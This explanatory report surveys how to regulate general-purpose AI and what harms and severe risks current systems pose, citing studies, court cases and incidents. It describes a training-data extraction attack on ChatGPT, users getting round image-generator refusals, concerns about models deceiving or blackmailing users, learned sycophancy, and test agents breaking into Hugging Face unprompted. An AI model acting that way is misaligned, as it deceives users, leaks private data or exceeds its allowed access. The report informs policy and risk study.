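# Anticipating and Mitigating the Risks of General-Purpose AI Through Regulation

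## What are general-purpose AI systems, and why are they hard to regulate?

General-purpose AI is software that can do many kinds of work and wasn't designed for any one in particular. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, coding agents such as Claude Code and image generators such as Midjourney. A single program can write a children's story, summarise a contract, repair a payroll system and explain a virology paper. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 bills on all kinds of AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

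Most product regulation starts from what the product is for. A lift inspector knows that a lift carries people up and down, and can ask what happens if the cable snaps. Nobody can list every such question for a general-purpose AI system, because its developers learn many of its uses only after release.

### How developers make a model, and what they build around it

The core of any such product is a *model*, a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The company that trains the model and offers it to others is the *developer*, or "provider" in EU law. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), divides the developer's work into stages.

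Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then *pre-train* the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model, this means repeatedly predicting a missing word, comparing the prediction with the real word and adjusting the model's weights slightly. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, treat this method, called self-supervision, as perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models. Although the model is trained only to fill in missing words, it develops an internal representation of language that it can also use to translate or write code. The EU's AI Act accordingly defines such a model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range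 of distinct tasks".

In *post-training*, the developer refines this base model by training it further on examples from a particular field or by using reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a computer can verify. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from giving the finished model more computing time to reason before it answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies try. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number of such companies in the United States at five to ten.

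A *system* is a product that combines one or more models with an interface, tools and filters. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. Giving a model that only answered questions a browser, a memory and some code that lets it plan turns it into an *agent* that can book a flight or rewrite a program. Filters, by contrast, block some harmful requests and replies. A model's abilities and dangers can therefore change after training ends.

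Developers also choose how to release a model. Many keep the model's parameters, or weights, on their own servers and sell access. Others publish an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall such a model or monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model kept on the developer's servers.

### Who knows what along the value chain

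Lawyers use the term *value chain* for the sequence of firms between a model's training and its effect on someone. In an invented but ordinary case, a developer sells access to its model to a software company, which uses it to build a product that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. A supermarket chain buys the product and uses it to fill a vacancy for a shift manager, and one applicant is rejected. The supermarket chain is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.

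The developer knows what data went into the model, which tests it ran and what weaknesses they found. If requests pass through its servers, it also holds the logs, and a January 2024 Brookings commentary points out that nobody else has the data to form a broad picture of how people use these models. But the developer did not build a hiring tool and may never have considered this use. The software company knows the instructions it gives the model and the changes it made, but it can do little to inspect what it bought. Firms that build on AI as a service cannot demand the necessary scrutiny from their suppliers, according to *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026). The supermarket knows the job and whether its managers read the applications or just accept the ranking. It may not know whose model the software uses or whether an update last month changed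 the results. The applicant knows only the outcome, and may not know that software was involved.

Real chains are less tidy. Google supplies cloud computing, data, models and finished applications, and much use of general-purpose AI doesn't involve a purpose-built product. In hiring, according to the Brookings piece, a recruiter may use a chatbot to summarise interview notes, while the candidate uses one for the cover letter and a former boss uses one for the reference.

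Unlike a general-purpose AI system, a bank's loan scorer is *task-specific*. It takes fixed inputs about an applicant and predicts whether that person will repay. The developer trains it on past loans with known outcomes and tests it on other past loans held back from training. The developer and the bank often work on it together, and both know it will be used only to score loan applicants.

### Four differences that matter to a regulator

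Regulators designed many of their AI oversight methods for systems like the loan scorer. Wang and colleagues identify four ways these methods fit general-purpose AI poorly.

General-purpose AI is a poor regulatory target because its uses raise different concerns. A children's story raises questions about suitable content, a legal draft about invented citations and client secrets, and computer code about security holes. By contrast, software that scores loans, screens tenants or sifts job applicants raises much the same worries about fairness and explanation wherever it runs, so one set of rules can cover all of it. The uses of general-purpose AI share technical features, such as the size of the model or the computation spent on training it. Regulators can measure these easily but learn little from them about any particular harm. On this view, the resulting rules are broad in scope and shallow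 in substance.

General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate than narrow systems. The tester of a loan scorer knows what to measure and what inputs to expect, and a second tester should get the same figures. For a general-purpose model, testers rely on benchmarks, which are sets of questions used as proxies for broad abilities such as reasoning. Benchmarks often resemble real work only loosely, and a model can behave quite differently after fine-tuning or when its instructions are reworded. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results before release and performance in real use the *evaluation gap*. Wang and colleagues see this problem in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to judge before release whether a model could cause "critical harm", even though that depended in large part on users and organisations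 the developer had never met.

General-purpose AI also involves areas of law that the loan scorer did not. A system that produces text, images and voices can reproduce a protected work, libel someone or imitate a relative on the phone, and it might help someone make a weapon. Copyright lawyers apply tests of originality and fair use, while weapons-control specialists take a precautionary approach, using restrictions on materials and international oversight. A single AI statute may oversimplify both fields and overlook their experts.

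The value chain also makes liability hard to assign. Liability usually depends on whether a firm could have foreseen the harm, which is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Under American product law, component suppliers are liable for an injury mainly when their part was defective or they played a substantial role in integrating it into the product. This rule assumes that a court can still tell the component from the product. Once a firm has fine-tuned a model and merged it into an application, a court has to work out which change led to which behaviour, so the case becomes long and expensive. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape liability, because developers are few and powerful and control what they release.

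They mainly recommend that rules target uses and consequences, whatever the technique behind them. They cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which applies to recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, producing similar traits with risks that may be as large or larger. They also want regulators to look beyond AI to every step that leads to a harm. For example, someone who wants to build a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill, and the state can screen buyers of the materials.

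### Dangers that arise in the model

Others reply that the user of a product cannot fix some faults in the underlying model. In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, researchers led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued against exempting general-purpose models. They wrote that the risks "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer", because downstream firms lack the resources and access to deal with them all. If developers could pass on responsibility with a standard disclaimer, they would profit from other firms' applications without being accountable for any of the damage.

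In a simple example from Curl and Rozenshtein, an attacker can trick a base model into revealing its training data, and the applications that firms build on that model can inherit the vulnerability. The supermarket in the hiring example could not fix this vulnerability and would probably not know it existed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan apply this argument to *frontier models*, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. If such a model came to deceive people, the tendency would have formed during training, and users could rarely detect it. It makes little sense to put the duty on users when the worry is that the system might defraud or blackmail them. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that researchers disagree about what the early experiments on deception mean, and they would rather regulate large developers as companies than attach duties to particular models. *Open Problems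 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds an argument from ordinary safety engineering, where the first step is to make the product itself less hazardous. For a model, that means keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, though the paper doubts how far developers can control the outcome this way.

The two positions partly overlap. Wang and colleagues accept rules on the technology itself as a last resort, provided that rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits exceed its costs. A required filter that stops image generators from making sexual pictures of real people might qualify. AI Now wanted regulation throughout a product's life, including its applications. They still disagree about how many dangers justify rules on the technology itself.

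Curl and Rozenshtein offer a useful test based on how much context one needs to recognise the harm. Sexual images of children are harmful in any setting, so it makes sense to act early in the chain. Whether an invented speech is satire or misinformation depends on how people publish and receive it, which only those close to the use can see. Detailed advice on virology falls in between, since it might speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that a company whose coding agent is far more capable than the model inside it should also bear part of the responsibility, and developers can help by passing on detailed documentation of their tests.

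### The tools of regulation

Whoever the law addresses, it can use two kinds of rules. An *ex ante rule*, such as a duty to test a model before release, applies before any harm occurs. An *ex post rule* imposes a consequence for harm that has happened, such as a payment to the victim. The main regulatory tools combine the two in different ways.

| Tool | What the law demands | When it works | Difficulty with general-purpose AI |
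|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company reports how it built and tested a model, or what went wrong | Before or after harm | Reports can expose trade secrets |
| Licensing | The company obtains permission before it trains or releases a model | Before harm | The authority needs rare expertise and must predict harms |
| Standards | The company meets a shared technical specification, such as a set test | Mostly before harm | Developers can tune a model to pass the test |
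| Liability | The company pays for damage it is responsible for | After harm, though the threat deters | Several firms may have contributed |

Curl and Rozenshtein note that prevention is more valuable when harm is fast or irreversible, but it requires predicting the harm and may lead to rules that are too broad. If regulators wait, they can learn from real cases, but victims suffer in the meantime, and some cannot afford a lawyer. Even when victims sue, it may remain unclear who is to blame. In tort cases, courts often look for the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. When a chatbot gives false medical advice, the developer could have trained it to be more careful, the deployer could have added a warning, and the patient could have asked a doctor.

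### Risk, uncertainty and three classes of danger

The choice of regulatory tool depends heavily on what anyone can know in advance. Strictly, *risk* means the odds are at least roughly known, as when a bank uses years of loan records to estimate how many borrowers will default. *Uncertainty* means nobody can calculate the odds or, sometimes, even list the outcomes. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, takes this distinction from the legal scholar Julia Black. Fry argues that for powerful new models, both the effects and their likelihood are unclear, so a label such as "high risk" implies a calculation that nobody has shown. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, makes a similar complaint about the EU AI Act's term "systemic risk", which he reads as a stand-in for not knowing.

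Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that no rule can prevent a harm nobody could have foreseen, and therefore prefers rules for specific uses over generic ones. Wang and colleagues respond that catastrophes have little or no track record, and that by the time there is one, it may be too late. This creates the *evidence dilemma*, the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting for proof.

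In everyday use, "risk" covers both ideas. Bengio and colleagues use the word in this loose sense and sort risks by how the harm comes about, which doesn't require estimating probabilities. In *malicious use*, a person deliberately uses the system to do harm. In a *malfunction*, the system fails or escapes the control of the people who run it. *Society-wide effects* result from mass adoption, even when each product works as intended. Bengio and colleagues call these effects "systemic risks", but the EU AI Act uses that phrase only for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

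The same legal tool will not suit all three kinds of risk. A malfunction may leave an identifiable victim who can sue an identifiable company. A fraudster may be anonymous, or in a country whose courts will not help. And there is nobody to sue if thousands of employers each decide that they need fewer junior writers.

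## What harm do current systems already cause?

General-purpose AI already harms people in ordinary use, but some of these harms are much easier to count than others. Fraud victims complain to the police, but nobody records who trusted a wrong answer. The broadest collection of evidence is the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, which covers evidence up to December 2025. This edition covers only risks from the most capable models and omits bias, privacy and copyright, which were in the 2025 edition.

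### Fraud and impersonation

Many frauds depend on a false identity, which generative AI makes cheap to produce. A cloning program can turn a recording of someone's voice into new speech, so a caller can pose as a grandchild in trouble or a company's chief executive. The FBI also lists fake social media profiles and identity documents among scammers' methods, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Some executives have authorised transfers of millions to such impostors.

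The FBI counted these frauds separately for the first time in its report on 2025. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land gives the center's totals for all online crime as 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion, so AI was mentioned in about 2% of complaints, which accounted for about 4% of losses. The average loss was about $40,000 when a complaint mentioned AI and about $21,000 overall. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, which was most of the total but a small part of the $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams.

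iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its count of AI-assisted fraud may be too low. The count includes only complaints that mention AI, and victims who never suspected a cloned voice have no reason to mention one. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Other victims are too embarrassed to report anything. The figures also don't show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI, and they cover only one year, so they can't show a trend.

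Tools for spotting fakes offer limited help so far. In one experiment, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that viewers correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%. Detection software performs about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) than on the collections researchers normally test it on.

### Sexual images made without consent

A "nudify" app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. Many such tools cost little or nothing and require no technical skill. Most of the apps explicitly target women. Some mainstream image generators refuse these requests, but users can sometimes get around the refusal or switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

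The best estimate of how many people are victims of deepfake pornography comes from a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made it of them. The true share could be higher, because people can report only the images they know about. In Britain, 15% of adults say they have seen deepfake pornography. Evidence on children is weaker. Schools have reported pupils making sexual images of classmates, mostly girls, but Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts on how common this is. One study they cite is based on the views of 17 American educators.

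A single widely used product can quickly change the scale of the problem. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed a sample of images from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. It estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The estimate does not measure how many depicted real people without their consent.

Developers can limit the harm from fake intimate images to some extent by removing sexual material from the training data, which makes such images harder to produce with the finished model. In 2023, researchers found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image models, including Stable Diffusion. Labelling these images as AI-generated does much less to reduce the harm than it might for a fake news clip, because the image humiliates its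 subject even when everyone knows it is fake.

### Manipulation and influence

Manipulation means influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, whereas rational persuasion relies on honest argument. Researchers disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation, and most experiments measure only whether people changed their minds. Participants rate their agreement with a statement before and after reading a text or talking to a chatbot.

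In the largest experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested many models on 76,977 people. Conversations with the models shifted agreement on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. Persuasiveness rose by around 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

AI is not clearly more persuasive than human writers in short texts. Among 25,982 people who read static messages on policy, AI-written messages moved opinion by 9 points and human-written ones by 8. In another experiment, AI-written propaganda moved readers by 21 points, slightly less than the 23 points for real covert propaganda. AI persuasion can also be beneficial. Costello and colleagues (2024) had a chatbot argue with 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories. Their belief fell by 16.5 points and was still lower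 two months later.

A smaller experiment comes closer to manipulation in the strict sense. Researchers asked 1,506 people to write about social media with an AI tool whose suggestions favoured one side. After five minutes, the writers' own opinions had moved 13 points in that direction, and fewer than 30% noticed any bias.

These effects are much less evident outside the laboratory. Only around 1% of the content that social media users or moderators flag as misleading is AI-generated, and AI companies that investigated influence campaigns on their own services found little evidence that people shared the material widely. One explanation is that writing was always a small part of the cost of propaganda, and a campaign still has to get its message in front of people. Those people also hear rival views, and they have more to lose from a false belief than participants in an experiment do.

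That explanation applies to public posts more than to private conversations. Companies have begun to place sponsored content in chatbot replies and to use AI sales agents, and outsiders can see little of what each user receives. Developers may also unintentionally train models to please people. If training rewards answers that users rate highly, a model can learn to agree with users, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. Nobody has yet measured how much this changes what people believe over months of use.

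### False answers and misplaced trust

A chatbot can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, an error known as a *hallucination*. Lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that chatbots made up. An airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that bereaved passengers could claim a reduced fare after their trip. Leading models can pass medical exams, but in one medical study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the questions. Newer models recall facts more accurately than those of a year or two ago, so this percentage is a poor guide to current products. No study has counted how many patients followed bad advice.

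A person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may act before anyone has checked. Bengio and colleagues list a case in which an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. When several agents work together, one agent's mistake can spread to the others, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. So far there is little evidence on how often such failures happen in commercial use.

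People are also poor at catching AI systems' errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort or when they already had a favourable view of AI. This is a problem for any rule that relies on a human reviewer. A manager who is supposed to read job applications as well as the software's ranking of them, for example, may simply approve the ranking when tired and faced with 200 files.

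Heavy use might also weaken the skills that a reviewer needs. In one study, the rate at which clinicians found tumours without AI had fallen by about six percentage points three months after their clinics introduced an AI aid, though other changes over those months might explain the drop. A survey of 666 people linked heavier use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking, but the participants rated their own thinking, and people who dislike hard mental work may use AI more.

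### Discrimination, privacy and copyright

Several harms start in the text and images that developers use to train models. Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, warned that models can absorb stereotypes from this material and amplify them. Because many firms build on a few models, a bias in one of them could reach thousands of products.

Hiring is the easiest place to test for racial and gender bias. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), at the University of Washington, added names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women to more than 500 real résumés, then had three open-weight language models match the résumés to job descriptions. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and women's names in 11%. Since the rest of the résumé stayed the same, the name must have caused the difference. But the experiment involved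 no real vacancies, and the models date from 2024. Employers rarely publish whom their software rejects, so nobody knows how many people have missed out on a job this way.

Models can harm people's privacy by revealing true information about them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while it began reproducing passages from its training data instead, including personal contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages with about $200 of queries. OpenAI later blocked the technique. The experiment showed that a commercial model had memorised personal information, but it did not measure how often ordinary users encounter it.

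Creators and developers disagree about whether training AI on copyrighted work is a harm. Authors and artists object that developers copied their work without permission and now sell a product that competes with them. Developers reply that a model learns general patterns from the works, much as a reader does. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but could not build a library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle the case.

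European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a London court held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because the models could reproduce them almost word for word. There is no reliable estimate of how much income writers and artists have lost.

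### AI companions and the young

*AI companions* are chatbots designed for emotional conversation, often in the role of a friend or partner. Some have tens of millions of users. Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 404 regular users, who most often said they continued out of enjoyment or curiosity. The worry is that training a chatbot to keep people engaged may also make them dependent on it.

In the largest recent study of young users, the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a sample of more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (Век, 2026) reports 15,925. A third of the respondents had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those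 who had used AI as a companion must also have had human friends.

Respondents who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. The chatbot could make users lonelier by taking time away from other people, but it could equally be that lonely people seek out chatbots. Something else could also lead to both, such as an unhappy home where a teenager feels lonely and turns to a chatbot because no adult will listen. The survey asked each person only once, so it cannot separate these explanations, as its authors point out.

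Other results from the survey make the third explanation worth taking seriously. The young people without any kind of friendship differed from the rest mainly in lacking a trusted adult outside the family. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) also reports that wellbeing was more closely related to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. Neither result rules out harm from chatbots, because a product can make an already lonely person worse off.

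Among the studies of AI companions that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, some found more loneliness among heavy users, others found that chatbots reduced loneliness, and one found no measurable effect on dependence or social health. Few studies follow users for long. To learn whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use companions more, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a companion or go without, and follow both groups for months. Specialist chatbots for mental health have brought small to moderate improvements in managing depression.

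Severe cases involve a small share of chatbot users, but that still amounts to many people. OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07%. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, so these shares come to about a million and 490,000 people, respectively. Many of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT. Journalists have described suicides and psychotic episodes after long conversations with chatbots, and some research suggests that chatbots can reinforce delusions in vulnerable people. There is still no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness.

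### Jobs

AI affects employment by changing how people do particular tasks. If a copywriter can produce twice as much with a chatbot, the employer may sell more copy and keep the whole team, or sell the same amount and employ fewer people. The outcome depends largely on whether customers want more copy. New and junior workers are most exposed because employers often give them the routine tasks that AI does well.

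In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which compares American white-collar employment with what it would be if its 2005–2019 growth had continued. That trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, but there were about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing workers.

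The shortfall is the gap between actual employment and a trend line. Anything that slowed office hiring after 2019 would widen it, so it does not prove that AI is the cause. The researchers name two other possible causes: interest rates rose, which makes expansion more expensive, and many companies stopped hiring after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

They also found a pattern that points more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for beginners in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while the share across the whole economy barely changed. However, the industries that use AI most may also be the ones that hired too many people in 2021. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. It is spending more than $500 million on retraining and similar programmes, and its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI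 Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used records of Claude use to sort 321 occupations by their actual use of AI. They then compared how pay and employment changed in heavily exposed occupations and in the others, before and after 2023. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the heavily exposed group, and by more among low earners, but there was no detectable effect on employment. This differs from the finding of missing jobs, though the two studies could both be right. The data end in 2025, and the measure of AI use counts only Claude. Because the study compares occupations with each other, it would also miss a decline that affected all office work.

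Earlier studies also disagree about AI's effect on employment. National data from Denmark and the United States showed no link between AI and total employment. Yet since late 2022, employment has fallen among younger Americans in the most exposed occupations, while it has held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations. Effects are clearest in freelance work, where clients can replace workers quickly. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, but demand for freelancers who program machine-learning systems rose by 24%. Official statistics may miss some of the new work because they don't easily capture jobs that emerge from new technologies, a problem that Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* examines.

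The evidence best supports a limited effect of AI on some beginners and freelancers. It does not yet show that AI has reduced total employment.

### Which harms does existing law reach?

Much of this conduct was unlawful before anyone used AI for it. A caller who cloned a voice to trick someone out of money is still committing fraud. Employers may not reject applicants because they are Black, even if they use purchased software to do it. The difficulty is more often finding the person responsible, proving what caused the loss, or showing that the law recognises the loss at all.

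| Harm | Existing law | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation | Criminal law on fraud | Police may be unable to identify the offender or may have no power abroad |
| Sexual images without consent | Criminal law on intimate images in many countries | Some laws cover sharing an image but not making it |
| Manipulation | Consumer law, if someone deceives a buyer | Most political persuasion is lawful |
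| False output | Consumer law and negligence | The victim must prove fault and a resulting loss |
| Discrimination | Equality law in hiring, housing and credit | Applicants seldom know why they failed |
| Privacy | Data protection law | Developers cannot easily delete one person's details from a trained model |
| Copyright | Copyright law | Courts disagree about training and memorised works |
| Dependence on companions | Consumer law and product liability | The user usually needs a recognised injury or a deceptive claim |
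| Fewer jobs | Employment law on dismissals | Nobody has a claim to a vacancy that never opened |

Courts and tribunals have already applied existing law to AI products. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about the airline's rules on bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. In the United States, a federal court has allowed job applicants to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplies screening software, and not only against the employers that use it. Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent causes the harm, especially if several agents took part and nobody can tell which one made the mistake.

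AI companions are the clearest example of a gap in the law. Product liability law can apply if a user suffers a serious injury. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring such a claim against the company behind Character.AI, a companion app, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it includes medically recognised damage to mental health. But suppose a 16-year-old talks to a companion for five hours every night and slowly stops seeing friends. There is no diagnosis and no financial loss, and the company may have advertised its product truthfully. Even if a court accepted loneliness as an injury, the family would still have to prove that the companion caused it.

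## Which severe risks do current systems pose, and how strong is the evidence?

Fraud and false answers usually hurt one person or firm at a time, but three other risks could harm thousands of people at once or cause irreversible damage. People could use AI to break into computer systems or to help make a biological or chemical weapon, and AI systems could act outside their developers' control.

Evidence on these risks comes from laboratory tests, controlled studies and real incidents. Laboratory tests score a model on a set of tasks, which measures ability but leaves out most real-world obstacles. Controlled studies compare people given AI with people given only the internet, and the difference in how well they do is called *uplift*. Real incidents prove that something can happen, but they seldom show how much AI contributed or how often to expect similar incidents.

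### Cyberattacks

In a typical intrusion, the attacker chooses a target, looks for a weakness in its software, writes code to exploit that weakness, and then moves through the network to whatever is worth stealing or destroying. This takes skilled people a lot of time. AI raises the danger if it lets less skilled people do the work, or lets one skilled group attack many more targets.

The laboratory evidence is strongest for AI's ability to find software flaws. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, the organisers planted flaws in real software. Bengio and colleagues report that one AI system found 77% of them on its own, along with some flaws nobody had planted. Results on other tests were uneven. One system finished in the top 3% of a 2025 hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional contest. Some tests let the model read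 the target's source code, which real attackers often cannot do.

Criminals and governments already use AI for hacking. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools and AI-written ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI developers say state-linked groups have used their models to study published software flaws, write code for hacking tools and avoid detection. In November 2025, one developer reported an intrusion in which its models did 80–90% of the work and people made only the critical decisions.

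When Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish. AI systems still lost track of long operations, ran irrelevant commands and failed to recover from simple errors. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone directing them to. No criminal was involved, so the incident mainly concerns control of AI systems, but it also showed that AI can complete a real intrusion.

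In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos, a model that it described as better than its competitors at finding software vulnerabilities. It kept the group small because hackers might exploit the model. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that some unauthorised users still gained access. OpenAI (2026) noted that by July, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute showed that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain complex operations over long periods.

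In June the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced models might be able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses within months. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) notes that their statement named no AI company. The warning was a forecast, which is weaker evidence than a documented attack.

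#### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps payments and messages private by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. Bengio and colleagues gave encryption as an example of something AI could not break, because breaking it requires precise numerical reasoning. Within months, AI was finding weaknesses in cryptographic methods.

In July Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms. One of the weaknesses was in reduced versions of AES, a common encryption standard. These first findings were theoretical, and L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test* reports that they did not threaten systems in use. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classes the work as a "hazard", meaning it could plausibly lead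 to harm but had not done so.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that secure the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing programming errors will not remove them. The two companies want organisations to move faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

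Turning a weakness into a working attack still takes further work. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American security agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, however, the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their switch. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, remained confident in its post-quantum standards and advised organisations to move their high-risk systems first. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption as a whole, but they also recommended moving quickly.

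Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and withheld their methods. This makes it harder for criminals to copy the work, but it also prevents outsiders from estimating how much more effort an attack would take. Switching to new encryption is slow, and it does not protect encrypted data that someone has already copied and stored in the hope of reading it later.

#### Has AI made attacks worse overall?

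Nobody has measured how much AI adds to the total damage from cyberattacks, which is the best reason for doubt about the cyber risk. Reported attacks have increased, but companies have also become better at detecting them. Up to the end of 2025, AI had mostly made familiar methods faster or cheaper. Bengio and colleagues think AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes. They think it played a limited part in the theft of data and passwords, and that other causes probably mattered more.

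Defenders can use the same abilities. Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine, which the engine's developers could then repair. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how quickly each side adopts the tools. Criminals can adopt them sooner because they can accept failures, while a hospital or power company needs to know that an AI tool is reliable before letting it change important software, and there is no standard way to check.

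### Biological and chemical weapons

The main worry about biological weapons is that a person who wants to make one may lack only the knowledge. Some of that knowledge is in textbooks and papers, which AI can find and explain. Much of the rest is *tacit* knowledge, the practical skill that scientists usually acquire in the laboratory. AI can supply some of this too, for example by working out why an experiment failed, but it cannot provide regulated materials or do the physical work.

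Models do well on written tests of such knowledge. In one, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. But written tests don't show whether someone could follow a model's advice, and Bengio and colleagues found mixed evidence that models help people in practice. Experiments on actual weapons could break national law or international treaties, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

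#### Why developers added safeguards in 2025

Several leading developers have a *safety framework*, a document that sets out which risks the company tracks, the level of risk at which it acts, and the actions it takes. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra protection against biological or chemical misuse, such as filters on questions and answers. None had definite proof that its model could help a novice make a weapon.

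Anthropic's tests did not show that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's danger level, but the company could not rule out that further testing would show this. OpenAI also lacked "definitive evidence" about GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, and called its decision precautionary. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning that it might be approaching the company's limit.

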